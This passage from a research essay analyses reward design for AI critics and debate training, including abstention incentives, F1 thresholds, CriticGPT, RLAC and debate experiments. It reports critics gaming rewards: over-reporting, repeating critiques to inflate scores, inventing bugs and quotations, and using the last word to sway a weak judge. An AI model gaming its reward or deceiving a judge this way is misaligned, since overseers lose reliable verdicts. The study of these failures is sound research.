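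A designer might respond by lowering the penalty for false alarms. In the basic formula this always raises the aligned share, but that formula assumes the judge never condemns a sound output. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) models enforcement that can hit the innocent. Stronger penalties for wrongful arrest reduce false positives but increase crime, while penalties that are too weak worsen investigations and also weaken deterrence. In a related extreme case in the appendix, the catch reward is high enough that the critic challenges everything, because honest errors and mistaken verdicts supply enough catches even when the producer always tries to behave. With a 10% rate of honest error, an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, this takes a catch reward of about 3. Every output then goes to the judge, so the critic no longer saves any work.

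### Two models that write and test code

Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea on programming problems, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder as both producer and critic. The producer writes a Python program or abstains. The critic reads the problem and the program, then either abstains or writes one test that the program should fail if it has a bug. A separate set of tests shows whether the program is correct.

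Training ran for 80 rounds. In each round, the producer trained for 75 steps against a frozen critic, then the critic trained for 75 steps against the frozen producer. Two of the runs kept their rewards fixed throughout.

| Outcome | Default rewards | Binary rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Producer: correct program | 1 | 1 |
| Producer: wrong program, critic exposes it | −1 | 0 |
| Producer: wrong program, critic doesn't expose it | 0.1 | 0 |
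| Producer: abstains | 0.1 | 0 |
| Critic: exposes a wrong program | 1 | 1 |
| Critic: test wrongly fails a correct program | −1 | 0 |
| Critic: test passes a correct program | 0 | 1 |
| Critic: test misses the bug | −0.15 | 0 |
| Critic: invalid test | −2 | 0 |
| Critic: abstains on a correct program | 0.05 | 0 |
| Critic: abstains on a wrong program | 0 | 0 |

In a third run, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, or reward profiles, at the start of each round. These were the default and seven variations, some of which rewarded the producer more for abstaining, some of which penalized missed bugs more heavily, and one of which penalized false alarms more heavily. After each round, the controller scored the two models on held-out problems, giving 1 for a correct program that the critic left alone, 0.5 for a wrong program that it caught, 0.1 for an abstention, −0.3 for a false alarm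 and −1 for a missed bug. The controller chose profiles by Thompson sampling, which draws a random estimate of each profile's value, with more spread for profiles it has tried less, and picks the profile with the highest estimate.

The main measure was the solver hallucination rate, the share of all outputs that were wrong programs. On 200 held-out problems, it began at 0.619 and fell to 0.286 with the controller, 52% below the 0.598 reached with default rewards, the best alternative. It ended at 0.608 with binary rewards and 0.622 for a producer that trained alone.

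### Why the fixed rewards failed

With default rewards, the critic was abstaining on 99.7% of programs by round 46. This also removed the producer's incentive to abstain, because an unexposed wrong program earns 0.1, the same as an abstention, and a correct one earns 1. If the critic had exposed half of the wrong programs, the producer would have earned more on average by abstaining whenever its chance of writing a correct program was below about 38%.

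Agarwal and colleagues say that the critic lost its incentive to challenge programs once correct ones became common. The held-out results fit this explanation poorly, since at least 60% of attempted programs were still wrong at the end of training. Under these rewards, a critic whose challenges always exposed a bug when there was one should keep challenging until about 49% of programs are correct. Unless the training problems were much easier than the held-out ones, the difficulty of writing a good test probably mattered more. Suppose 60% of programs are wrong, and the critic's tests expose 30% of those and never fail a correct program. The penalty for an invalid test is 2, so silence has the higher expected reward once about 5% of the tests are invalid.

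Binary rewards had the opposite effect on the critic. It received 0 for abstaining and 1 for a harmless test of a correct program, so it kept writing tests. But the producer received 0 for a wrong program whether or not the critic exposed it. The producer's reward gap was therefore zero, and no amount of checking could have deterred it from producing wrong programs.

### Did adapting the rewards make the difference?

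The producer trained under the controller abstained often, mostly on problems it would have failed. When forced to answer, it failed on 86% of the held-out problems it would have skipped, compared with 58% of all problems, so it had learned something about which problems it could solve.

It is less clear that choosing rewards adaptively caused the improvement. The controller rotated through the eight profiles almost evenly, using each between 8 and 11 times in 80 rounds, and its final estimates of their values lay between 0.260 and 0.278. Averaged over the run, the producer's reward was about 0.17 for abstaining and about 0.02 for a wrong program that went unexposed. With those averages, abstaining has the higher expected reward on any problem where the producer has less than about a 16% chance of success, even if the critic never speaks. A fixed profile with the same averages or a random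 rotation might have produced much of the improvement, but Agarwal and colleagues compared the controller with neither.

Their tests of mixed pairs also suggest that the producer mattered more than the critic. On the controller's scale, the initial pair scored −0.053. Pairing the fully trained producer with the initial critic raised the score to 0.176, while pairing the initial producer with the fully trained critic raised it to 0.085.

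Rewarding abstention without a critic was not enough. When the producer trained alone and received a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, it abstained on 97.5% of held-out problems and solved 1.5%. Wrong programs carried no penalty in that run, so abstaining should have had the higher expected reward only where the chance of success was below 10%. Group normalisation is a likely reason for the collapse, because it can make a reward of 0.1 count as much as a reward of 1.

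On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest tasks, the controller's producer had a hallucination rate of 0.568, compared with 0.840 under binary rewards. Yet its overall value was lower than that of the binary-reward run, the producer trained alone, and even the untrained model. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to too much abstention on problems harder than those in training. But when they forced the producer to answer the problems it had skipped, 99% of the answers failed, so it had given up very few correct programs. The scoring may explain more of the loss. A wrong program that the critic catches scores 0.5 and an abstention scores 0.1, so a wrong attempt is worth more than an abstention if the critic catches more than 73% of them.

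Each result comes from a single training run, so the confidence intervals account for the choice of problems but not for variation between runs. The rewards also relied on known correct answers. Two of the eight profiles penalised the producer for bugs that the critic had missed, which a designer can't do when the critic is the only way to find them.

### Checking what nobody flagged

Without an answer key, it is hard to tell whether a quiet critic is leaving flaws unchallenged. If it catches 10 flawed outputs in 100, it could have challenged all the flawed outputs or only half of 20. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that sees only the number of offenders its agent detects. When several levels of monitoring would produce the same observable outcome, the authority can induce only the lowest of them. Increasing the expected punishment can then weaken deterrence, because it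 lowers the highest level of monitoring the authority can induce.

Agarwal and colleagues propose sending every flagged output to the judge, along with a random share of the unflagged ones. Neither model knows in advance which outputs the judge will review. If the judge finds a flaw that the critic let through, both models can lose reward. Because the designer fixes the share, the scheme restores some of the advantage of moving first.

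Suppose the judge reviews 10% of unflagged outputs and the critic loses 5 for each flaw found that way. The critic then loses 0.5 on average when it stays silent about a flawed output. In the running example, this lowers the probability of a flaw at which the critic should speak from 40% to 30%. Even if the critic never speaks, the producer still loses 10% of its reward gap on average for a flawed output, so a gap above 3 deters it from submitting one to gain 0.3.

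The protocol still depends on the judge, and on the critic flagging flawed outputs more often than sound ones. If the critic mostly flagged sound ones, the judge's false alarms could cancel the deterrent effect. Nobody has yet tried the protocol in training. Agarwal and colleagues compare it to the economist David Rahman's 2012 result that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest. The equivalent for a critic would be outputs with planted flaws.

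### Leaving the work to another critic

Adding critics increases the chance that one of them finds a flaw, but it can also weaken each critic's incentive to look. Suppose 40% of outputs are flawed, each critic who looks independently misses 60% of flaws, looking reduces a critic's reward by 0.1, and all critics receive 1 if any of them exposes a flaw. The first critic to look adds 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, to its own expected reward. A second would add only 0.096, because the first would already have found some of the same flaws. That is less than the 0.1 it would lose by looking, so it does better not to look. Four critics would catch 87% of flaws if they all looked, but with this reward only one looks, and it catches 40%.

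If a single critic is enough to find any flaw, a larger group can be less reliable than a smaller one. A lone critic would always look for flaws, but with the same costs and rewards, each of several critics who can't coordinate looks only some of the time. The chance that nobody looks is about 6% with two critics, 16% with four and 21% with ten.

Rewarding each critic for the errors it finds itself removes this problem, but the judge may receive the same complaint several times. Agarwal and colleagues also warn of cascades in which critics copy each other's false alarms. They suggest rewarding complaints that contribute to a correct verdict, but concede that it may be hard to tell which ones do. They did not test any setup with more than one critic.

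Each additional critic tends to help less, even without free-riding. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), an AI agent that revised its work after independent reviews averaged 62.7% accuracy with one critic, 64.4% with two and 65.8% with four. Since the critics worked independently, overlap in what they noticed is a more likely cause than free-riding. *Pramana* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong. If critics shared a reward, such overlap would make a second critic's effort worth even less.

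*VeriLLM* (2025) addresses free-riding among computers paid to verify a language model's output. A verifier could accept everything without checking and rely on the others to be honest. To prevent this, each verifier must commit to the results of its own computation before it learns which parts the system will inspect, and it loses a deposit if they don't match. This works because running the model again produces numbers that others can compare, whereas a critic that reports no flaw in an argument leaves no comparable record that it read the argument.

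## Why do critics report too many flaws?

A critic that chooses not to abstain must still decide how many flaws to list. In the simplest case, the judge scores each reported flaw separately, so the penalty for a false alarm doesn't void the credit for the rest of the list. The best length then depends on how the reward for a confirmed flaw compares with the penalty for a false alarm, and some reward schemes that researchers have tried penalize false alarms little or not at all.

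### When is one more flaw worth reporting?

Let a confirmed flaw earn *v* and a false alarm cost *f*. Reporting a suspected flaw that is real with probability *p* earns

*pv* − (1 − *p*)*f*

on average, which is above zero when

*p* > *f*/(*v* + *f*).

If the penalty for a false alarm equals the reward for a confirmed flaw, the critic should report any flaw that is more likely real than not. If the penalty is three times the reward, it should report only flaws that are more than 75% likely to be real.

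A gullible judge gives the critic reason to report flaws it is less sure of. Suppose the judge confirms every real flaw but also believes 30% of false alarms. If the critic gains as much when the judge accepts a flaw as it loses when the judge rejects one, it should report anything with more than a 29% chance of being real. If the judge believes half of all false alarms, the critic loses nothing on average by reporting flaws it has made up.

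Many researchers score critics by recall, the share of real flaws that the critic reports. Rewarding recall alone sets *f* to zero, which also sets the bar to zero, so the critic does best by reporting every flaw it can think of. If the reward is for precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, the critic does best by reporting only the flaw it is most sure of.

The usual compromise is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals

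2 × real flaws reported / (flaws reported + real flaws in the output).

One more report always adds 1 to the bottom of the F1 fraction. It adds 2 to the top if the flaw is real, which has probability *p*, so it adds 2*p* on average. The fraction rises if 2*p* is larger than its current value. A critic that works down its list of suspicions, from most to least likely, should therefore stop when *p* falls below half the F1 score it has reached. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves more generally that if the probabilities are accurate, the best threshold for reporting is half the highest achievable F1 score. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold is never above 50%.

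Suppose a critic has six suspicions about each output, which have probabilities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 of being correct, and every real flaw is among them. Over many such outputs, the scores are as follows.

| Flaws reported | Chance that the last one is real | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reward if *v* = *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 90% | 32% | 0.468 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 80% | 56% | 0.660 | 1.2 |
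| 3 | 0.55 | 72% | 75% | 0.735 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 64% | 89% | 0.745 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 55% | 96% | 0.701 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 48% | 100% | 0.644 | −0.3 |

If a true report gains as much as a false one loses, a critic's expected score is highest with three reports. It is highest with four under F1 and with all six under recall. The fourth report is more likely false than true, but its probability of being true is above the F1 threshold of 0.37.

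The F1 bar for reporting a flaw also falls as the critic gets worse. Lipton and colleagues show that a classifier with no information maximizes its expected F1 by flagging everything. If each suspicion has a 10% chance of being real and the critic can't tell them apart, the best F1 score is about 0.18 and the bar is 9%, so the critic should report them all, although nine in ten are false alarms. Training with an F1 reward could therefore encourage long lists early on, when the critic is still poor at telling real flaws from imagined ones.

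### What happened when researchers rewarded recall

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba provide the most direct evidence in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They trained generative reward models, which read a question and two answers, write a critique of both and name the better one. Developers can use these verdicts to train other models.

The usual training reward is 1 if the model picks the answer that people preferred. With only two options, a model can often pick the right one for a bad reason. Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with those of human reviewers and found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were based on flawed critiques. Some of these critiques were false, and others were true but trivial.

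They therefore added a reward for the critique itself. GPT-5 mini extracts the core arguments from the trained model's critique and from a human critique of the same answers, then scores how well they match. The trained model receives −1 for an invalid format, 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one. A right verdict also earns a bonus of up to 1 if the match score exceeds 0.5.

In a preliminary test on 49 critiques that people had marked as sound or unsound, recall and F1, used as match scores, both gave the right assessment 86% of the time with GPT-5 mini. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with minor arguments included, recall reached 94%, the best result of any method. But recall stopped being a reliable measure when Wang and colleagues used it as a training reward. The model learned to write too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark performance got worse.

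F1 was more stable, but it also failed after enough training. The responses became very long, the reward for critiques rose implausibly, and the reward for correct verdicts fell. The model had learned to repeat the same critique over and over.

Although F1 is supposed to penalise extra reports, repeating a matching argument raises the score if the scoring model counts each copy as another match. Suppose the human reviewer made two points, and the critic matches one and adds a wrong one. Its F1 score is 0.5, just short of what the bonus requires. If it writes the matching point three times and the scoring model counts all three, its score rises to 0.75. This explanation is a reconstruction, but it fits the remedy, since Wang and colleagues changed the scoring prompt to check first whether the critic was repeating its arguments.

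They give no figures for either failure or for the effect of the remedy, so the evidence establishes the direction of the problem and not its size. The finished method did help. Across seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% with the critique reward and 61.6% without it. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but its seven scores don't add up to that.)

A successor removes the incentive to repeat. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, have a second model draw up a list of key points that a good critique of the two answers should cover. A third component marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect, and the score is

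2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect).

Each key point counts once, so copies don't raise the score. For points on the list, the threshold for including one is again half the current score. But the formula doesn't count criticisms that aren't on the list, so an invented flaw doesn't lower the score unless it also misstates a key point. The model therefore has no reason either to add such flaws or to leave them out.

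### From too few flaws to too many

The first problem that researchers noticed in trained critics was that they reported too few flaws. Saunders and colleagues, who trained their critics without a reward, tested whether a model's critiques mention all the flaws it can detect. They sampled two summaries at a time and chose the better one either by the model's own score for whether a summary had flaws, or by rejecting the summary whose model-written critique people judged more severe. The scores led to better choices than the critiques did, which suggests that the model could detect problems it didn't put into words. The gap was about the same for larger and smaller models.

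The result did not hold on addition problems or reading-comprehension questions, where the critiques were the better guide. Saunders and colleagues also warn that the scores may have reflected something other than flaws, such as the writing style of a person whose summaries tended to be poor.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to review computer code. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one flaw that a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall ratings, and trained the critic to produce critiques that the reward model scored highly.

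McAleese and colleagues found that contractors preferred their critic model's reviews to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. But the critic invented bugs and raised trivial points far more often than people did. They also found that critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

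Reinforcement learning alone made the critic more conservative, with higher precision and lower recall, so it did not cause this over-reporting. The critic probably became more conservative because the contractors were told to favour accurate, concise critiques and to mark down trivial points. In some tests the trained critic covered fewer serious problems than ordinary ChatGPT, although it had received less training overall. McAleese and colleagues added a search to get longer critiques.

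1. The system forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage of the code, and samples four versions of the comment that follows.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the system keeps the best two.
3. The system removes the ending of each and forces another quotation, so the critic has to raise a further problem. It again samples four versions of each and keeps the best two.
4. After four rounds, the system has 28 critiques. It picks the one with the highest value of reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

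The length modifier is the amount added to a critique's score for each flaw it reports. A critique with one more comment wins if the comment lowers the reward model's score by less than the modifier. Developers can therefore raise the modifier to favor critiques with more comments, even if the reward model rates them lower, without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which averaged two, three, four and five comments per critique, and used the one that averaged four as their standard.

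Longer critiques covered more of the serious problems but also contained more spurious ones. McAleese and colleagues could not say which balance between the two would be best for training other models, because finding out would take a separate round of data collection and training for each.

### Cheaper rewards and their side effects

Contractors took about 50 minutes to review one piece of code, so later researchers looked for rewards that don't need a person to rate every critique. These rewards have changed critics' behavior in different ways.

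One option is to reward the critic for a correct verdict. *Critique to Verify* (2025) trained a model to judge whether mathematical solutions were right. When the training data contained unequal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the model drifted towards calling every solution wrong. If 80% of the solutions are wrong, a critic that calls every one wrong is right 80% of the time without checking any of them. Training on equal numbers of each solved the problem.

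Another approach is to let the producer revise its answer and reward the critic based on the answers before and after. *Critique-RL* (2025) tried several versions of this on school mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model. The critic became too conservative and encouraged the producer to leave its answers alone. *Critique-RL* suggests this happened because such rewards depend on whether the critique helps the producer, not on whether the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones.

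Some critics have trained without drifting toward reporting too many or too few flaws. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains one model to alternate between reasoning and criticising its own steps, and reports that the model flagged 23% of steps when about 19% were wrong. The two rates are close, but the model may not have flagged the right steps. Even if it caught every wrong step, about one flag in six was a false alarm.

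Developers can also ask for restraint. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a prompt that tells a flaw-finding model that one or two precise findings are better than several generic ones, and that an empty list is a valid answer. This may work for a model that isn't being trained. But in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions still learned to nitpick, because its reward favoured objections.

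### One error at a time

In *RLAC*, the critic must name exactly one suspected error, which an external validator then confirms or dismisses. The critic therefore does best by naming the error most likely to be real.

This greatly reduces the number of checks. The comparison method, FactTune-FS, checks every fact in every biography. When both methods trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to write eight-sentence biographies, *RLAC* used 76,800 checks and 88.9% of the resulting facts were correct, while FactTune-FS used 438,949 checks and reached 86.7%. With four-sentence biographies, *RLAC* used 38,400 checks instead of 168,735 and was again more accurate, by about one point. The test covered only 50 people, so the gains in accuracy are uncertain. In programming, *RLAC* ran about 192,000 tests during training, compared with 7.86 million for a method that ran all available tests, and its average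 benchmark score was slightly under one point higher.

Even at the end of the biography training, most of the critic's challenges were false alarms. They did little harm because the validator dismissed them and the producer received its full reward. Early in training, when the critic's challenges were often trivial or wrong, the share of correct facts dipped from 65.3% to 64.1% before rising.

Training therefore depends on the validator. In a test with the 4-billion-parameter model, *RLAC* replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones. After training, 60.7% of the model's facts were correct, compared with 81.7% with the working validator and 61.9% without training. A moderately unreliable validator may still be good enough. The programming experiments used a simulated solution to decide whether a test was valid, and training helped even though this introduced some errors. *RLAC* did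 not test error rates between these two cases, so it is unclear how reliable the validator has to be.

### False alarms in automated code review

Code review is a good place to measure false alarms because tests can often show whether a program works. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) gave five models programs and descriptions of what each program should do. The models often rejected correct programs, even with a minimal prompt, and more elaborate prompts made this much worse. In many cases, they accepted faulty programs less often than they rejected correct ones. Claude 4.5, for example, usually accepted no more than 6% or 7% of faulty programs but rejected correct ones at a moderate to high rate. The study did not reward models for reporting flaws, so asking for more detailed criticism may be enough to produce more false alarms.

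Critics can raise false alarms without listing many objections. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on proposed bug fixes. The 232 reviews that rejected a fix contained 293 findings, or about 1.3 each, so the models were not padding their reviews. Most of the false alarms were objections to behaviour that the official fix shares. The reviewer had noticed something real about the code but wrongly counted it as a defect. In another 163 reviews, the model named a specific functional concern but passed the fix anyway. Counting a reviewer's concerns can therefore give a very different impression from counting its rejections.

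Scoring methods for review tools can bring back the incentive for long lists. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) measures how often a tool finds a known defect, and gives credit if at least one comment identifies it. Extra comments can therefore raise this recall score but never lower it. The benchmark balances recall with a second score, the share of comments that are useful. But useful comments include valid suggestions about style and performance, so a tool that reports doubtful bugs can keep the second score high by also making easy suggestions. This does little harm in a benchmark, but using the two scores as a training reward would encourage such padding.

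### What cheap reports did to bug bounties

Software projects have long paid outsiders for finding flaws. In a bug bounty programme, anyone can report a security flaw and be paid if the project confirms it. Someone whose report is rejected usually loses only the time spent writing it, and having to spend that time used to discourage weak reports.

Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and a credible report takes $50 worth of work. Sending the report is profitable on average if the flaw has more than a 5% chance of being real. If a language model can write the report for $1, that threshold drops to 0.1%, but the project still has to do the same amount of work to read it.

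*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, permanently closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. At that rate, maintainers have to read more than 20 reports for each real flaw. The paper also reports that HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, paused its Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026 because it could not keep up with the volume of AI-assisted submissions. This account is second-hand, and other factors may have contributed to both decisions, but the pattern is what the threshold predicts when false alarms take almost no effort to send.

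The comparison with trained critics is not exact, because a project can ban a sender or stop paying, and people care about their reputation. These deterrents don't apply to a critic in training, and its reward can stay the same for thousands of rounds.

### Does it matter if the judge can dismiss false alarms?

A critic that raises many false alarms may still be worth having if checking a report takes little work and missing a flaw creates much more. Suppose the judge needs three minutes to check a reported flaw, and a flaw that nobody reports adds an hour of work later. A report is then worth checking if the flaw has more than a 5% chance of being real. The 37% F1 bar in the earlier example is too high by this standard, and a critic that follows it withholds reports the judge would want.

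Tests of CriticGPT provide some support for this view. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless, and asked people to look again wherever it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second reviewers checked answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%. Most of CriticGPT's reports had little effect on the ratings, but they still led people to hundreds of unnoticed errors. However, the reviewers saw the critiques, and some may have believed incorrect complaints.

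Missed flaws may also do more damage than false alarms when the critic's verdict is used as a training reward. In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) study critics for AI agents that operate apps and websites. They argue that passing a failed attempt is especially harmful because training then reinforces the wrong behaviour. They would accept a modest rise in wrongly rejected successes to let fewer failures pass, once the critic passes nearly all successful attempts.

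The argument depends on the judge recognising false alarms, which judges often can't do. Saunders and colleagues caution that misleading critiques of good outputs may look the same as good critiques of bad ones. In the CriticGPT experiments, contractors who started from the model's comments could run the code and look things up, and they often deleted some of the comments. Their finished reviews still contained more invented and trivial problems than those of contractors who worked alone.

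Adding more AI reviewers does not always solve the problem. In *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 AI agents, including some told to refute the claim, unanimously endorsed a report of a serious vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that the vulnerability did not exist. A judge can dismiss false alarms easily and reliably when it can run a test or look up a fact, as in *RLAC*, but much less so when it has to weigh one opinion against another.

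Automatic filters fall in between. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) used language models to sort warnings from a company's conventional bug-finding programs. The best method was right about 93% to 94% of the time and took much less time than manual review. But its recall was below the 90% that companies expect, so people still had to check some warnings. The tests also dealt mainly with memory errors, which follow clearer patterns than most bugs.

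Checking a report takes some effort even when it is easy, and a critic whose reward ignores that effort has no reason to limit the number of reports. A designer can correct this by rewarding the critic for each confirmed flaw according to how much catching it benefits the user, and deducting an amount for every report that reflects the judge's effort in checking it. The critic's threshold for reporting a flaw then becomes 5%, the same as the judge's. This deduction is the audit penalty from the inspection game, applied to each reported flaw instead of each challenged output. It works only if the judge rules correctly, since a critic can also earn the reward for a false alarm that the judge believes.

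A long list of false alarms can get a sound output rejected even if the judge rarely believes any one of them. Suppose the judge believes only 5% of false alarms, but one accepted flaw is enough to reject the whole output. A sound output then has a 5% chance of rejection if the critic raises one false alarm, and a 40% chance if it raises ten independent ones. If the penalty for a rejected output equals the reward for an accepted one, and the critic misses no real flaws, the producer should abstain unless it is at least 53% sure of its answer with one false alarm, or 83% sure with ten. An over-reporting critic can therefore make a producer abstain even when its answer is probably right.

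## Does debate stop the padding or move it to the critic?

A critic rewarded for each flaw it lists has reason to list too many. In debate, the judge instead gives one verdict on the whole output, and the producer receives *r* while the critic receives 1 − *r*. Additional objections therefore increase the critic's reward only if they sway the judge further.

### Why a critic in debate rarely concedes

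Game theorists call such rewards constant-sum. Suppose a mathematical solution is right and the judge, hearing no objection, would cast seven of its eight votes for the producer. A critic that concedes earns 0.125. If it instead complains about an ambiguity in the problem, it earns 0.25 if one more vote switches and still earns 0.125 if none does. Conceding earns more only when a weak objection would make the judge trust the solution more. The critic therefore loses almost nothing by raising a false alarm, and training pushes it to object to everything.

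This doesn't necessarily ruin the producer's training, which depends on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. The numbers below are invented, and the last column assumes that 70% of the answers are right.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 95% | 60% | 35 points | 78.5% |
| Harsh critic | 30% | 2% | 28 points | 50.4% |
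| Critic that always wins | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 30% |

The harsh critic makes the verdicts about as reliable as coin tosses, but the producer still earns 0.28 more on average for a right answer than for a wrong one. If the critic wins every time, the producer gains nothing by being right.

### Is a lying critic acceptable?

In a post that accompanies their paper, Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic may lie, as long as the producer's answers come out correct and aligned. After training, the developer keeps only the producer's first answer and discards the critique. The critic's job is to attack that answer as strongly as possible, and they compare it to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the facts are.

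The argument is weaker for a developer who wants to use the critic after training. The post suggests that someone suspicious of a deployed model could sometimes run the full debate to catch bad behaviour. A critic that has learned to object to everything would flag a problem every time, even when the model had behaved well.

Rewarding the critic's bluffs is also in tension with the post's own case for debate. Kenton and colleagues worry that a model rewarded for cheating in training may become more willing to cheat elsewhere, and they want debate to catch the cheating before it earns a reward. But the critic and the producer share weights, so each bluff that earns the critic a reward also changes the model that writes the answers. It is somewhat reassuring that the producer didn't pick up the judge-fooling tricks that appeared in the run without a critic, but Kenton and colleagues did not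 test whether the model became less honest outside the debate.

### Two points of accuracy and no decline

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. Their judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers compared debate to training on the judge's verdict alone and to training on the true answers, which served as an approximate upper limit.

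| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The figures pool three runs with the judge alone and four debate runs with different word limits and prompts, but only one run used the true answers. The paper estimates a 99.87% probability that debate has a higher peak than the judge alone, but says this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

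After the peak, accuracy declined with the judge alone but stayed close to its peak with debate. This is the more useful result because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there. Debate took longer to reach its peak, since only about half of each batch trained the solutions and the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two roles stable.

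The critic also kept the judge checking solutions step by step. Without one, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. In one debate, the producer found a minimum by plugging in a value from the edge of a range. The critic objected, in under 100 words, that no positive numbers could produce that value, and the judge confirmed this. In another, the producer correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence, but the critic claimed that the solution contradicted itself in handling a zero first term. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

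### What happens without a word limit

All the debate runs described above limited the length of the critique. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. The producer's accuracy then collapsed, as expected from the last row of the invented table. Kenton and colleagues give no figures for these runs. The over-output here was in the number of words, since the critic's prompt asked for a single decisive error.

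Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse, though the critic could still reason privately at any length. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated the debate, but the producer's accuracy held steady. Peak accuracy was similar under all three limits, so there is no sign that 50 words were too few for these problems. Kenton and colleagues still consider the limits a drawback, because a critic may need more room to explain a subtle error. They also think that, with current models, debate training will by default produce a critic that fools the judge unless the designer restrains it. The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before writing and can tailor its attack, whereas the producer has to prepare for any objection.

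The instructions to the critic made less difference than the limits. The "Honest Broker" critic learned to nitpick even though its prompt described misleading the judge as a failure of its role. Under the other prompt, "Incentive-Aligned", the critic was never to call a solution correct. If it found no error, it was to name the part of the solution that most deserved the judge's attention. A critic can do this truthfully for a sound solution without revealing that it is sound, but training eroded this restraint too.

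A critic can be rewarded for honesty when there is an answer key. In a separate test, the researchers froze the producer and trained only the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the true verdict. This suggests that the model could learn to recognise a sound solution and that persuading the judge was harder. The judge may have been too erratic to learn from, or too unlikely to change its initial assessment. Preliminary debates that allowed draws, the closest these experiments came to abstention, did no better than training with the judge alone.

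### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues tested a less capable judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its responses to under fifty words. The critic then routinely bluffed, making up quotations from the solution or claiming that the producer had misread the problem, and the judge was easy to sway. The judge's verdicts got worse faster than the standard judge's, but more slowly than with no critic.

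Letting the producer rebut the critique undid much of the damage. The weakened judge then trained the producer to nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge did with a single critique, though the producer also resorted to capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals. Adding a rebuttal did not help with the standard judge.

In another run with the weakened judge, both players were prompted to mislead it. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them. The producer's accuracy still peaked at about the same level as in ordinary debate, so a dishonest critic can make the verdicts unreliable without stopping the producer from learning.

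### Better answers, worse verdicts

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme version of the same split in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both producer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, with a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. In the longer of their two protocols, the producer proposes a solution, the critic responds, the producer rebuts and the critic replies last.

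The producer's accuracy rose throughout training and ended higher than in training without a critic, but lower than in training with true answers. After the first 50 steps of the longer protocol, however, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, and its accuracy dropped sharply.

The transcripts show that this was because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer protocol it also learned to call the solution correct in its first turn and attack it in its last, when the producer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly when Qwen itself was the judge.

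Wells and colleagues blame the lack of a reward for honesty and the fact that the critic has the last word. They suggest either penalizing the critic heavily whenever the producer can identify a critique as spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. The penalty would again discourage false alarms, but someone would have to decide which critiques are spurious, and a judge that has just believed a spurious critique is badly placed to do that.

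The researchers compared the protocols using a single random seed, and they had put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts. The gain in accuracy is therefore less certain than the change in the critic, which they observed with both judges.

### When the critic is free to agree

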